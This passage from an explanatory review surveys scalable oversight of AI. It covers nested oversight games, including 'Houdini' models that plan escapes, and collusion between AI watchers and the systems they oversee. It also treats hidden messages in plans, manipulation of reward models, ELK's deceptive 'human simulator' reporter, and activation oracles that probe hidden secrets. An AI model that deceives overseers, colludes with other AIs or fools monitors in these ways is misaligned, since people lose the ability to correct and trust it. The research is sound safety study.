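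### Predictions for a gap of 400 points

For a gap of 400 points, even the best chain fails most of the time in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a single judge would get by flipping a coin. Wargames has the lowest rate, 9.4%, although its Guards improve faster than its Houdinis. A single step can't do better than the best chain, so the first Guard in Wargames must start far behind.

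The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. According to the researchers' online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success in these games falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. In the full paper, however, the success rate for Debate levels off at about 50%, the rate a judge would get by guessing.

These are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models are only 274 Arena points apart, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that the ratings would not level off.

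Mafia shows how this can go wrong. Villagers should be able to win fairly often by chance, although Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate. Suppose the villagers agree to draw lots each day and vote out whoever loses. If the game begins at night, five players are left for the first draw and three for the second, so the villagers catch the Mafia with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or 47%. If it begins by day, the probability is 38%. Both are far above 13.5%. Either a strong Mafia can talk the villagers into doing worse than chance, or the straight line runs past the point where the lower plateau should begin.

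The predicted rates are therefore poor forecasts, but the comparison between games is useful for designing an intermediary's job. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks in which overseers start ahead and gain more from intelligence than the systems they oversee.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if a chain has to succeed repeatedly, for example with every new generation of AI. If each round fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. That chance falls to one half after about 69 rounds with a 1% failure rate, and after about one round with the failure rate predicted for Debate. They call p the "Compton constant" when it describes the first superintelligent systems. The name refers to a probably apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the risk that the first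 nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

### Are the steps independent?

The researchers played single games between two sides and never ran a whole chain. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could worsen or reduce errors. In the example with a 300-point advantage and two steps, each step succeeds 64% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds 41% of the time. That rate rises to 64% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and falls to 28% if their failures never coincide.

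*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns of correlated errors where supervisors resemble the models they watch. Such errors don't by themselves lower the success rate of this kind of chain, because one failure is already enough to break it. They do more harm where a second overseer is supposed to catch what the first one missed.

A chain can have a useful guarantee without full independence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a related result for chains of reasoning steps. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε when all earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain of n steps succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires a similar condition when a person questions an AI over several turns. The AI's answers can steer later questions, so the limit on errors has to hold after every possible conversation. The four games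 provide only average success rates, which are not enough for this guarantee. A central AI that had learned how the lower overseers think might do much better than a Houdini without that knowledge.

The same multiplication applies when AI agents pass a task along. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a chain of k handoffs, where an agent has probability ε of asking for more authority than it should have at each handoff. Without any checks, the final action exceeds the original authority with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For five handoffs and ε = 5%, that is 23%. A check on the final action that refuses 90% of such actions would cut this to 2.3%. This calculation assumes independence too, and the book points out that a single adversary who controls the chain's input would violate that assumption. According to the book, the handoff from a person to the first agent is usually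 the best governed, and a handoff between two agents the worst. A check on authority also doesn't stop agents from gradually misunderstanding the task, which is the larger problem in the book's model at every chain length.

Extra layers may also add no information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passes on, a later judge can never have more detailed information than an earlier one. If the first summary of the power company's plan leaves out the hospital, ten more readers of that summary won't learn about it. The proof doesn't apply if the layers also pass on other evidence, such as records of which sources a system consulted. In nested oversight, each Guard faces its Houdini directly, so the higher overseers have fresh evidence, but the people at the bottom still depend on what reaches them.

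### What happens after an overseer wins

Suppose a watcher catches the central AI's predecessor hiding a backdoor. The watcher has won the game, but the company now has a model it knows is dishonest. To continue the chain, someone has to turn that model into a trustworthy overseer, and none of the four games tests whether this is possible. In the mathematics, a win counts as creating a trusted model. Retraining the model until it passed might make it honest, or might only make it better at hiding its dishonesty.

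Even a small chance of hidden dishonesty lowers a chain's success rate. Suppose the advantage is again 300 points and a model that passes oversight is secretly dishonest 10% of the time. The two-step chain relies on one such model, so its success rate falls from 41% to 37%, barely above the 36% for a single step. With three steps, the rate falls from 38% to 31%. A reader of the researchers' online summary raised the related question of whether Debate's success is limited by the judging model's own alignment and resistance to deception.

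The Houdinis were only playing adversaries, too. Engels and colleagues instructed ordinary models to deceive because they could not retrain many of the commercial ones. A model briefly playing a villain may be less inventive than one that has learned to pursue its own aims. The Houdinis also only planned an escape in a story, which is different from carrying one out.

A single game also leaves out the effects of repeated interaction. *SocialGym* (2026) compared ten language models in many kinds of games and found that their ratings spread further apart the longer the players interacted. The standard deviation was 26 Elo points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in open-ended ones. If the same holds for oversight, a short test will understate the danger a stronger system would pose after months of work with its overseer.

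*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses agents that take many actions in sequence, and describes its method as complementary to this work. It presents a protocol with formal guarantees for use during deployment, rather than estimating how often an overseer of a given ability wins. The protocol combines rules that make an agent act cautiously with conformal methods, which use cases with known outcomes to control the error rate.

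### Does general capability make a good overseer?

Engels and colleagues assume that more capable models are better overseers, so their chain becomes stronger at every step. The results of their own games mostly support this assumption, but those of later experiments are less consistent.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified Mafia until one exchange decided the game. The Mafia member has killed one villager, and a detective has found out who did it. Three players are left: the Mafia member, who lies, the detective, who knows the truth, and a villager, who has to decide whom to believe. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the Mafia's chance of winning, p, roughly followed the formula

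ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the liar's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosure and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them.

The detective resembles a watcher, and the villager resembles the head of the power company. A watcher that knows the truth still has to tell it persuasively. If the liar is more persuasive than the watcher, a more sensitive judge does worse, because v multiplies the liar's lead. Llama 3.1 8B, playing the detective, did not reveal its role in 69.9% of games. Detectives won about 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last.

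General capability did not predict which models were good at detection. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, picked the right suspect 85.7% of the time, while the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Always choosing the generally stronger model as the next overseer could therefore weaken the chain.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) provides similar evidence from a test of nine language models as safety monitors, on a task where a 20-line program could achieve the best possible score. With full information available, the models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that score. The shortfall showed no clear relation to their general capability, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The same models scored almost perfectly once they were told what to compare, so ability was not the main obstacle. Better instructions may therefore help an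 intermediary more than a more capable model would.

Other studies of hidden-role games suggest that models may be better at lying than at detecting lies. *WOLF* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models deceived others convincingly but were bad at noticing deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) simulated 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o and used an automatic detector to guess who the Mafia were. The detector was less accurate on these games than on 28 games played by people. These findings are compatible with the steeper line for Guards in Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, since a skill can start low and still improve quickly.

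*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that the Elo formula predicted results well even in real game data that violated its assumptions, partly because players' strength changed over time. But the general score may not measure how well a model oversees other models. Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, and a pleasant style can raise a model's score without making it a better overseer. A deeper problem is that if people can't judge the central AI's work, they can't rate it reliably either, so nobody would know how large the gap was.

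Elo ratings also don't account for what an overseer can see, and a higher rating can't make up for missing evidence. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) observes that a company may have a capable monitor but lack the logs, reasoning traces or records of tool use that the monitor needs. This is likely when the company uses an AI that belongs to someone else.

### A chain that researchers have run

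Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a chain of models for teaching rather than for catching deception. A weak model answered chess puzzles, and a larger model learned from its answers, many of which were wrong. The larger model then taught a still larger one. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

When each student learned from a random selection of its teacher's answers, the chain gained little. The largest model solved 39.1% of the test puzzles at the end of the chain, compared with 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. The researchers then added a filter, a small network that used the teacher's internal state to estimate whether each answer was correct, and trained students only on the answers it rated highest. With the filter, the largest model solved 44.1% after learning directly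 from the smallest and 48.2% at the end of the chain. It did better than a model of the same size trained on the official solutions, which solved 40.0%. This may be partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles, although that alone did not explain the gain for the larger models. Some answers counted as wrong under the official solutions were also strong moves.

Errors did not multiply in this chain. A student can learn the right pattern from many examples even if some are wrong, whereas in the oversight games a single undetected deception counts as total failure. The filter also learned from puzzles with known solutions, which an overseer may lack, and it worked poorly when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task. No teacher was trying to mislead its student. The result supports using chains to pass on skills where people can check a sample of the answers, but a deceptive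 teacher could give correct answers on that sample and wrong ones elsewhere.

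## AI middle managers and the economics of the supervisor in the middle

In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, the Guard always tried to catch the Houdini. But a supervisor inside an organisation may benefit from staying quiet, as when a foreman covers for workers because he has to keep working with them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and their results are relevant to several proposals for placing AI systems between people and other AIs.

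### Three designs for the middle

Critch and Krueger proposed their reporting hierarchy, in which AI middle managers summarise the work below them for a person at the top, to guard against a scenario in which AI systems make huge numbers of business transactions with one another. Each transaction is profitable for somebody, but side effects such as pollution or runaway use of resources could add up to a catastrophe. People in business write to one another, which leaves a trail that governments can inspect. If AI systems leave no such trail, a government must either insist on human involvement and lose the economic gains, or let the systems run and risk losing control. Critch and Krueger want to make close oversight efficient enough that governments don't face this choice.

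The AI systems would keep records of what they tell one another, so that the person at the top can question a report from further down. These records would constrain the manager as well as the workers, because a manager has less freedom in writing a summary if the reader can ask for the original.

As a first experiment, Critch and Krueger suggest letting training determine which features of its work a lower-level system reports to the level above, and then requiring that people can read the reports. A system that is unsure what to do would also ask the level above. People could answer these questions only at the top or at most levels. Critch and Krueger lean towards most levels, which preserves jobs and skills and lets the law hold particular people responsible. They compare the arrangement to auditing. California requires charities with revenue of $2 million or more to hire an independent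 accountant, because the state's tax board would have more information than it could handle if it audited every organisation itself.

They also describe how the hierarchy could fail. An institution might put too few people in it, to move faster or avoid accountability, and the research would then have made AI more capable without making it safer. The people in it might also feel uncomfortable raising the possibility of an unprecedented disaster, so a risk that several of them privately worry about would never reach the top.

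Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides the work by role. Several AI models propose competing plans, and other models criticise them. People choose a plan with the critics' help. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate systems monitor progress and report. At the power company, one system would plan the switching and others would do it. A planner with a hidden purpose would have to get its plan past the critics and then rely on other systems to carry it out. Because those systems must be able to read the plan, the critics can read it too, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

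The intermediaries in this design are the critics and the monitors. Tallinn and Ngo start from the AI that does the work, which they call a delegate. It makes decisions on a person's behalf but has no lasting goals beyond the task she gave it. It never takes an action she has explicitly forbidden, even if it believes it understands her interests better than she does. To keep delegates trustworthy, people have to continue to evaluate them after release. Tallinn and Ngo want ordinary users to do much of this, and to mark a delegate down for going beyond its task even when they like what it did.

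When AI delegates become too capable for people to evaluate alone, people can use AI as a tool to help evaluate them. A reward model, for example, learns to imitate human ratings and can then rate billions of steps. People can also hand the judging to another AI delegate, which may have a supervisor of its own. Tallinn and Ngo call this recursive supervision. They expect some of it to arise unplanned, as when one self-driving car detects another driving erratically.

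Unlike a tool, which only has to be accurate, a supervising delegate must also be willing to report what it finds. Jean Tirole's theory of hierarchies deals with that willingness.

### What silence is worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, and the supervisor learns something about it that the principal cannot see. One example in an earlier working paper (Tirole, 1985) is a government, its defence department and a contractor; another is the economics profession, a thesis adviser and a student.

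If the principal can see every payment within the organisation, she can pay the supervisor the same amount whatever he reports. He then gains nothing by lying, so she learns what he knows and can reward the agent as if she had seen the work herself. But if payments can be hidden from her, the flat wage makes the supervisor cheap to bribe, because he loses nothing by keeping quiet. Tirole calls these payments "hidden transfers".

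Suppose the power company hires a contractor to bury a cable. The ground is equally likely to be rocky or soft. The contractor would abandon a job on rocky ground unless the company paid the full price, but work on soft ground costs the contractor 10 less. The company cannot tell which it is, so it pays the full price without proof that the ground is soft. An inspector on the site can prove this by taking a sample, which he can throw away but cannot fake. If he hands it over, the company pays the contractor 10 less.

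An inspector who never took bribes would save the company 10 on half its jobs, so he would be worth 5 per job, ignoring his wage. But on soft ground the contractor will pay up to 10 for his silence. Suppose side payments lose 20% of their value, perhaps because the two have to disguise them. The contractor's 10 is then worth 8 to the inspector, so the company must offer him a reward of 8 for the sample. On half the jobs, the company keeps 2 of the 10 it saves, so the inspector is worth 1 per job. If side payments lose none of their value, the reward has to be 10 and the inspector is worth nothing.

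In general, let q be the chance that evidence turns up, S the amount it saves, and λ the share of a side payment that gets lost. The reward must be (1 − λ)S, and the supervisor is worth

q × λ × S.

A more perceptive inspector raises q, but this does not help at all if λ is zero. Nobody in the example pays a bribe, because the reward makes bribery pointless, so an investigator would find no corruption. The company still loses 4 per job compared with having an incorruptible inspector.

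The contractor could also pay the inspector not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover such deals. Suppose that each inspection takes effort equivalent to 0.5 for the inspector, and that the two men negotiate before anyone knows what the ground is like. The contractor expects an inspection to cost him 5, so he can offer up to 5, which is worth 4 to the inspector. With a reward of 8 on half the jobs, looking earns the inspector an average of 4 minus his effort, or 3.5, so he takes the contractor's money. To prevent this, the company must raise the reward to 9, which halves the inspector's value to the company to 0.5. In the paper's model, a principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

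The 20% loss is also a simplification. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the cost of side deals instead of assuming it. That cost depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

Tirole's working paper gives a harsher example, in which a supervisor counts a worker's faulty pieces and can always report fewer than he found. The principal sees only that the pieces arrived. If the worker and supervisor can secretly exchange payments, the supervisor is "completely useless", however much the principal pays him. She does better if she later sees something that depends on quality and can tie the supervisor's pay to it. A supervisor who does not mind risk could even take over the whole business for a fixed fee, and would lose his own money by tolerating bad work. This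 remedy is of little use with a central AI, because no intermediary could compensate people for a catastrophe.

Most bribes in Tirole's account are non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to maintain, which Tirole uses to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around, even though newcomers know less about the work. He also predicts that organisations will rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to exchange for bribes.

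### Advice from an interested party

The inspector in the cable example could hide evidence but not invent it. But much of what an intermediary tells people comes with no evidence. Economists call this "cheap talk", meaning the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a speaker can still convey.

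Suppose the head of the power company must decide what share of the grid to shut down during repairs. Her adviser knows the right share, a number between 0 and 1, but she considers every value equally likely. Her loss is the square of her error. The adviser's loss has the same form, but he wants her to choose 0.1 more than the right share, and they both know this.

If she believed his figure, he would add 0.1 to it. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would then add more, so no exact figure can be credible. But he can credibly tell her which of a few ranges contains the number. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3".

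When she hears "below 0.3", she chooses the middle of that range, 0.15. When she hears "above 0.3", she chooses 0.65. An adviser who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 would like her to choose 0.4, which lies halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he does not care which message he sends. If the number is lower he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher he prefers 0.65. He therefore has no reason to lie about the range. For a bias b, the boundary between the two messages lies at

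½ − 2b.

A third message is possible only if the bias is below 1/12. At a bias of 1/4, the boundary reaches zero and the adviser's messages convey no information.

Without any advice, the head's average squared error is 0.083. The two messages reduce it to 0.031. If she let the adviser decide, he would always choose 0.1 too much, and the error would be 0.01. So if she knows that the bias is small, approving whatever he proposes works better than discounting his advice. With a bias above about 0.29, approving everything is worse than having no adviser. Someone who does not know how biased her AI adviser is cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

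Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and argue that effective control depends on who has the information. The head of the power company has the right to refuse the plan, but if she knows about it only from a two-page report that she cannot check, the report's author has much of the control.

### When a go-between improves the message

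*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that a neutral mediator between the adviser and the head can improve communication, even though each retelling can lose something, and that the best mediator adds noise.

Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.25, so the head learns nothing from what he tells her directly. A mediator privately asks him whether the number is above or below 0.2. The mediator passes on every "below", but changes one in six "above" answers, chosen at random, to "below". The head knows this rule. When she hears "above", she chooses 0.6. When she hears "below", she chooses 0.3 instead of 0.1, because the number may still be above 0.2. If the number is exactly 0.2, the adviser wants her to choose 0.45, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, so he has no preference between them. He prefers 0.6 if the number is higher and 0.3 if it is lower,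 so he answers honestly. Her average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063.

The noise works because it makes her react less strongly to a low answer. Without it, "below 0.2" would lead her to choose 0.1, and an adviser whose number was just under 0.2 would claim it was above. She would allow for this, he would exaggerate further, and soon neither message would carry any information.

The mediator in this example violates channel integrity, and the head benefits. This doesn't justify letting intermediaries alter messages as they see fit, because the head knows how often the mediator changes an answer, and neither the mediator nor the adviser chooses which answers change. She also has to know the adviser's bias to set the right amount of noise. Goltsman and colleagues find that when the conflict of interest is small, a long enough direct conversation does as well as the best mediator. Ivanov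 (2014) gives a condition under which mediation helps even when, as in the example, every direct conversation would be uninformative.

Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that for any bias of the adviser, some self-interested intermediary serves the decision maker as well as the best neutral one. In the example, an intermediary that wants the head to choose 0.15 less than the right share would serve her equally well. When it hears "above 0.2", it expects the number to be about 0.6 and wants her to choose 0.45. It is indifferent between the two messages, so it loses nothing by changing one in six. When it hears "below 0.2", it wants a very low choice and passes the message on. An intermediary that wanted exactly what she wants would pass on every "above", and the benefit of the noise would disappear. To use Ivanov's result, she would have to know both systems'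 aims and choose the intermediary whose bias offsets the adviser's.

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies communication through several intermediaries in a row. It shows that if nobody randomises, intermediaries can never improve communication, and their order makes no difference. A supplementary appendix by Ambrus and colleagues adds that making any intermediary more biased can only reduce what the chain can convey.

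The first adviser, for example, has a bias of 0.1 and sends either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". An intermediary told "below 0.3" expects the number to be about 0.15. If its own bias is 0.2, it wants the head to choose 0.35. That is closer to 0.15, the head's choice after "below 0.3", than to 0.65, the head's choice after "above 0.3". The intermediary therefore passes the message on honestly, although it is twice as biased as the adviser. If its bias exceeds 0.25, it says "above 0.3" every time, and the head learns nothing, wherever in the chain the intermediary stands.

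If the links do randomise, none of these conclusions holds, and a chain may help or harm. It can help even when the mediator is biased in the same direction as the adviser. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert* shows this for a version of the model with discrete values instead of a continuous range, but only if direct talk already conveys some information.

A manager can also choose who reports to whom. Migrow, in *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, finds that the manager should group employees with similar biases and, under simple conditions, have a single intermediary report to her. Employees in this model can only send messages. AI systems with similar aims might find it easier to make side deals, so applying this advice to them carries a risk that the model leaves out.

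### Training signals in place of wages

Developers reward AI systems with scores rather than wages, and training adjusts a model towards behaviour that scored well. To reward a watcher for evidence, as the power company rewards its inspector, they would give it a high score for each confirmed flaw it reports.

Employers use wages to appeal to aims that employees already have, but developers shape an AI's aims through training and may not get the ones they intended. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an AI that learns to follow instructions in a world full of traps. It scores well if it avoids traps to finish its tasks, but almost as well if it comes to value survival for its own sake. A watcher could similarly learn to care about finding flaws, or about the approval that follows a report. Tirole's principal knows that her supervisor wants money and can calculate what to pay, but a watcher's developers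 would not know what would tempt it.

A reward for reports is safe only if the watcher cannot fake them. The inspector's sample proves that the ground is soft, but a watcher that can write a convincing false accusation would earn the same reward without finding anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale that runs from talk in which lying has no downside for the speaker to evidence that the speaker can hide but not fake. In between, the speaker can lie but is worse off for doing so. Developers can move a watcher towards the evidence end by requiring it to attach logs or a test that anyone can run, and by penalising accusations that turn out to be false. Both remedies need somebody who can check at least some of the reports.

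The central AI can also corrupt a supervisor without offering it anything. Tallinn and Ngo quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that the standard theory of learning from rewards treats the reward as coming from outside the AI's world. But the person who gives the reward is part of that world, and an AI can raise its score by influencing her. If she penalises the manipulation she notices, the AI still gains from the manipulation she misses. AI supervisors have the same weakness. In experiments that Tallinn and Ngo describe, people stopped supplying new ratings to a reward model, and the AI that learned from it eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. The result was as bad as collusion, although the reward model had no aims.

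If a watcher has aims, a central AI could offer it favours in return for leniency. For example, if each system reviews the other's work, both can be lenient. They have much less to trade if the watcher reports on the central AI but the central AI has no say over the watcher. Even without a trade, the watcher might be lenient because two models from the same developer might prefer the same outcomes. Researchers have begun to test whether models side with one another. Designers could also try to build a watcher with no aims for anyone to appeal to.

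In other respects AI systems are easier to supervise than employees. Developers can record every conversation a model has and erase its memory so that it cannot return a favour, which no company can do with a foreman. In the cable example, if such measures raised the loss on side payments from 20% to 90%, the company could cut the inspector's reward from 8 to 1, and he would be worth 4.5 instead of 1. Making him better at detecting soft ground would add nothing, because he can already prove that the ground is soft whenever it is.

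### When collusion is a losing strategy

Drexler relies mainly on making side deals difficult to answer the common objection that superintelligent AIs set to check one another would all collude against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from a chapter of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he asks what would make collusion a bad bet even for an entirely selfish AI, and lists conditions that favour collusion and their opposites.

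| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector spoils it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Any two systems can communicate | Messages pass only through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, with little visible to others |
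| The systems all know that these conditions hold | The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Competing proposals produce better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results. He concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a set of superintelligent systems even if they could not trust any one of them.

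In the cable example, a single inspector is worthless if side payments lose no value, but adding a second inspector who might defect makes inspection worthwhile. Suppose the company sends two inspectors, each able to prove that the ground is soft, and offers a reward of 6, which they split if both report. An inspector who reports alone gets the whole 6, so the contractor must offer each of them at least 6 to keep quiet. The total of 12 is more than the 10 he stands to lose, so both inspectors report. The company pays 6 and saves 10, and the pair is worth 2 per job on average.

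This stops working if the contractor and both inspectors can make a binding agreement. The three have 10 to share if they stay silent, but the inspectors get only 6 if they report, so all three will stay silent. People usually have trouble enforcing illegal agreements, but two copies of the same model may not need to enforce anything, because each can expect the other to make the same decision.

Similarity between the AI systems is the weakest point of Drexler's case. Suppose that each of twenty critics has a 10% chance of exposing a deception. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none exposes it is 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 90%. Drexler notes in *The Open Agency Model* that his architecture describes only roles, so large models of any capability could fill any or all of them. A company could therefore use one model as planner, critic and monitor,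 which would keep the same roles but remove most of the diversity.

A lone defector also has to convince somebody. If nineteen critics approve a plan and one objects, the head of the power company needs a reason to believe the one. She can act on the objection if her engineers can check it. Otherwise she has to guess whether the critic is right, mistaken or trying to sabotage a good plan.

Other conditions on the list conflict with what people want from AI. An agent that manages a repair for weeks has to remember what it did, and other systems will see the results, so its decisions are neither one-off nor hidden from other systems. Limiting the channels between systems is also hard, because the critics have to read the plan and a clever planner might hide a message in it. Keeping the systems ignorant of their situation is harder if they learn from public writing about how people intend to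 supervise them.

One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that an organisation that consults people at every stage might be too slow to stop a hostile AI. The organisation might also drift even if each part behaved well, because every part would be under pressure to obtain a larger budget. Another reader replied that AI models could do the evaluating at full speed, by silently putting each question to 10 or 20 other models and comparing the answers. This reader argued that any deception would leave a record and that people would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them. The same reader estimated that the checking would multiply the computation needed by 10 to 20.

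The reply deals with the speed problem by replacing the people who were supposed to choose the plan with models of their preferences. Collusion among the evaluators would then matter more, since no person would look at a plan before the agents carried it out. The extra cost also gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to use fewer evaluators, or copies of a single cheap one.

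## Translators that put a stronger system's knowledge into words

In the economists' models, an adviser knows the answer and chooses what to say. Developers of an AI translator must first train it to report what the central AI knows, but they can only reward answers they can check. Suppose the central AI at the power company has worked out that the switching plan will damage a transformer that no sensor covers. A good translator would say so when asked. Its developers can train it on thousands of questions about plans their engineers understand, but the engineers don't understand this one.

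### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. The three worked with the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor that takes a planned series of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people watch the forecast video and approve a plan if the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end.

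A plan can pass this check because it protects the diamond, or because it leads to someone swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. If someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the video correctly. The researchers call this knowledge latent because it is inside the system but doesn't appear on the screen. To get it out, they add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

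People train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds out from the predictor's calculations where the diamond is and reports that. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
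| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases all resemble the top two rows, because people cannot supply the right answer for the bottom one. The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases and get the same score, so training does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel one case in a hundred, training favors a simulator that copies their mistakes, because it scores 100% and the honest translator scores 99%.

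To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on others. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's network may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator searches these points for the diamond and picks the matching value in the person's network. A simulator needs only the plan, the video and a model of how people draw conclusions from them.

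### Attempts to rule out the simulator

The researchers tested ideas by playing both sides of a game. A "builder" proposed a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" described a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. If the situation was plausible, they dropped the proposal.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result herself. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. If the operator exploits one and an observer thinks of only three others, the observer finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer answers incorrectly and is penalized. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter gets a perfect score in training but would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown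 to people.

AI assistants could teach the operator more, but the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person. The gap would close only if the assistants taught people everything the predictor knows, which might take much more computation than training the predictor did. For example, a system can become very good at predicting how proteins fold without anyone being able to explain its predictions.

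Other proposals penalise features that a simulator is likely to have. One is a penalty on complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. This penalty could favour the simulator instead if the predictor's concepts are so remote from human ones that a dictionary between the two is more complex than a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would make direct translation faster than simulation.

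The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. The video leaves many facts open, so honest answers should depend on more than what the video shows. A dishonest reporter can defeat this by picking at random from the stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary widely but give no information about the diamond.

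These worst-case arguments show that a perfect score on questions people can check doesn't guarantee honesty on the rest. They leave open whether training usually produces simulators, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter it would find. Where an AI's concepts are close to human ones, the honest translator may well be easier to learn.

### Models that read activations

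Researchers have since built reporters for language models. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations in plain language, and trained a second model to do it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained more general versions, called activation oracles. Each oracle is a copy of the model whose activations it reads, trained further on about a million examples.

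Some examples came from conversations in which an assistant had been told to behave in a certain way, such as acting like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to reproduce the words just before or after the passage the activations came from. The researchers knew the correct answer in every case.

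They then tested the oracles on things the text did not contain. In one test, 20 versions of a model had each learned to drop hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle that read their activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. On another kind of secret, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, having the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is" worked better than looking inside it.

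In another test, researchers trained several models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained copies of the openly available models were right about 5% of the time. An oracle often answers even when it has little to go on, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Someone without a list of the right answers would have received confident statements that were mostly false.

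The reason for the low score is unclear. The models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about the biographies correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. The facts may therefore have been only faintly present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes this from another possibility, that a concept is present but the oracle can't put it into the intended words.

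High scores can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, because its answers are what any reader of the text would conclude. The biography test guards against this because its text contained only a name.

### Descriptions that work like a code

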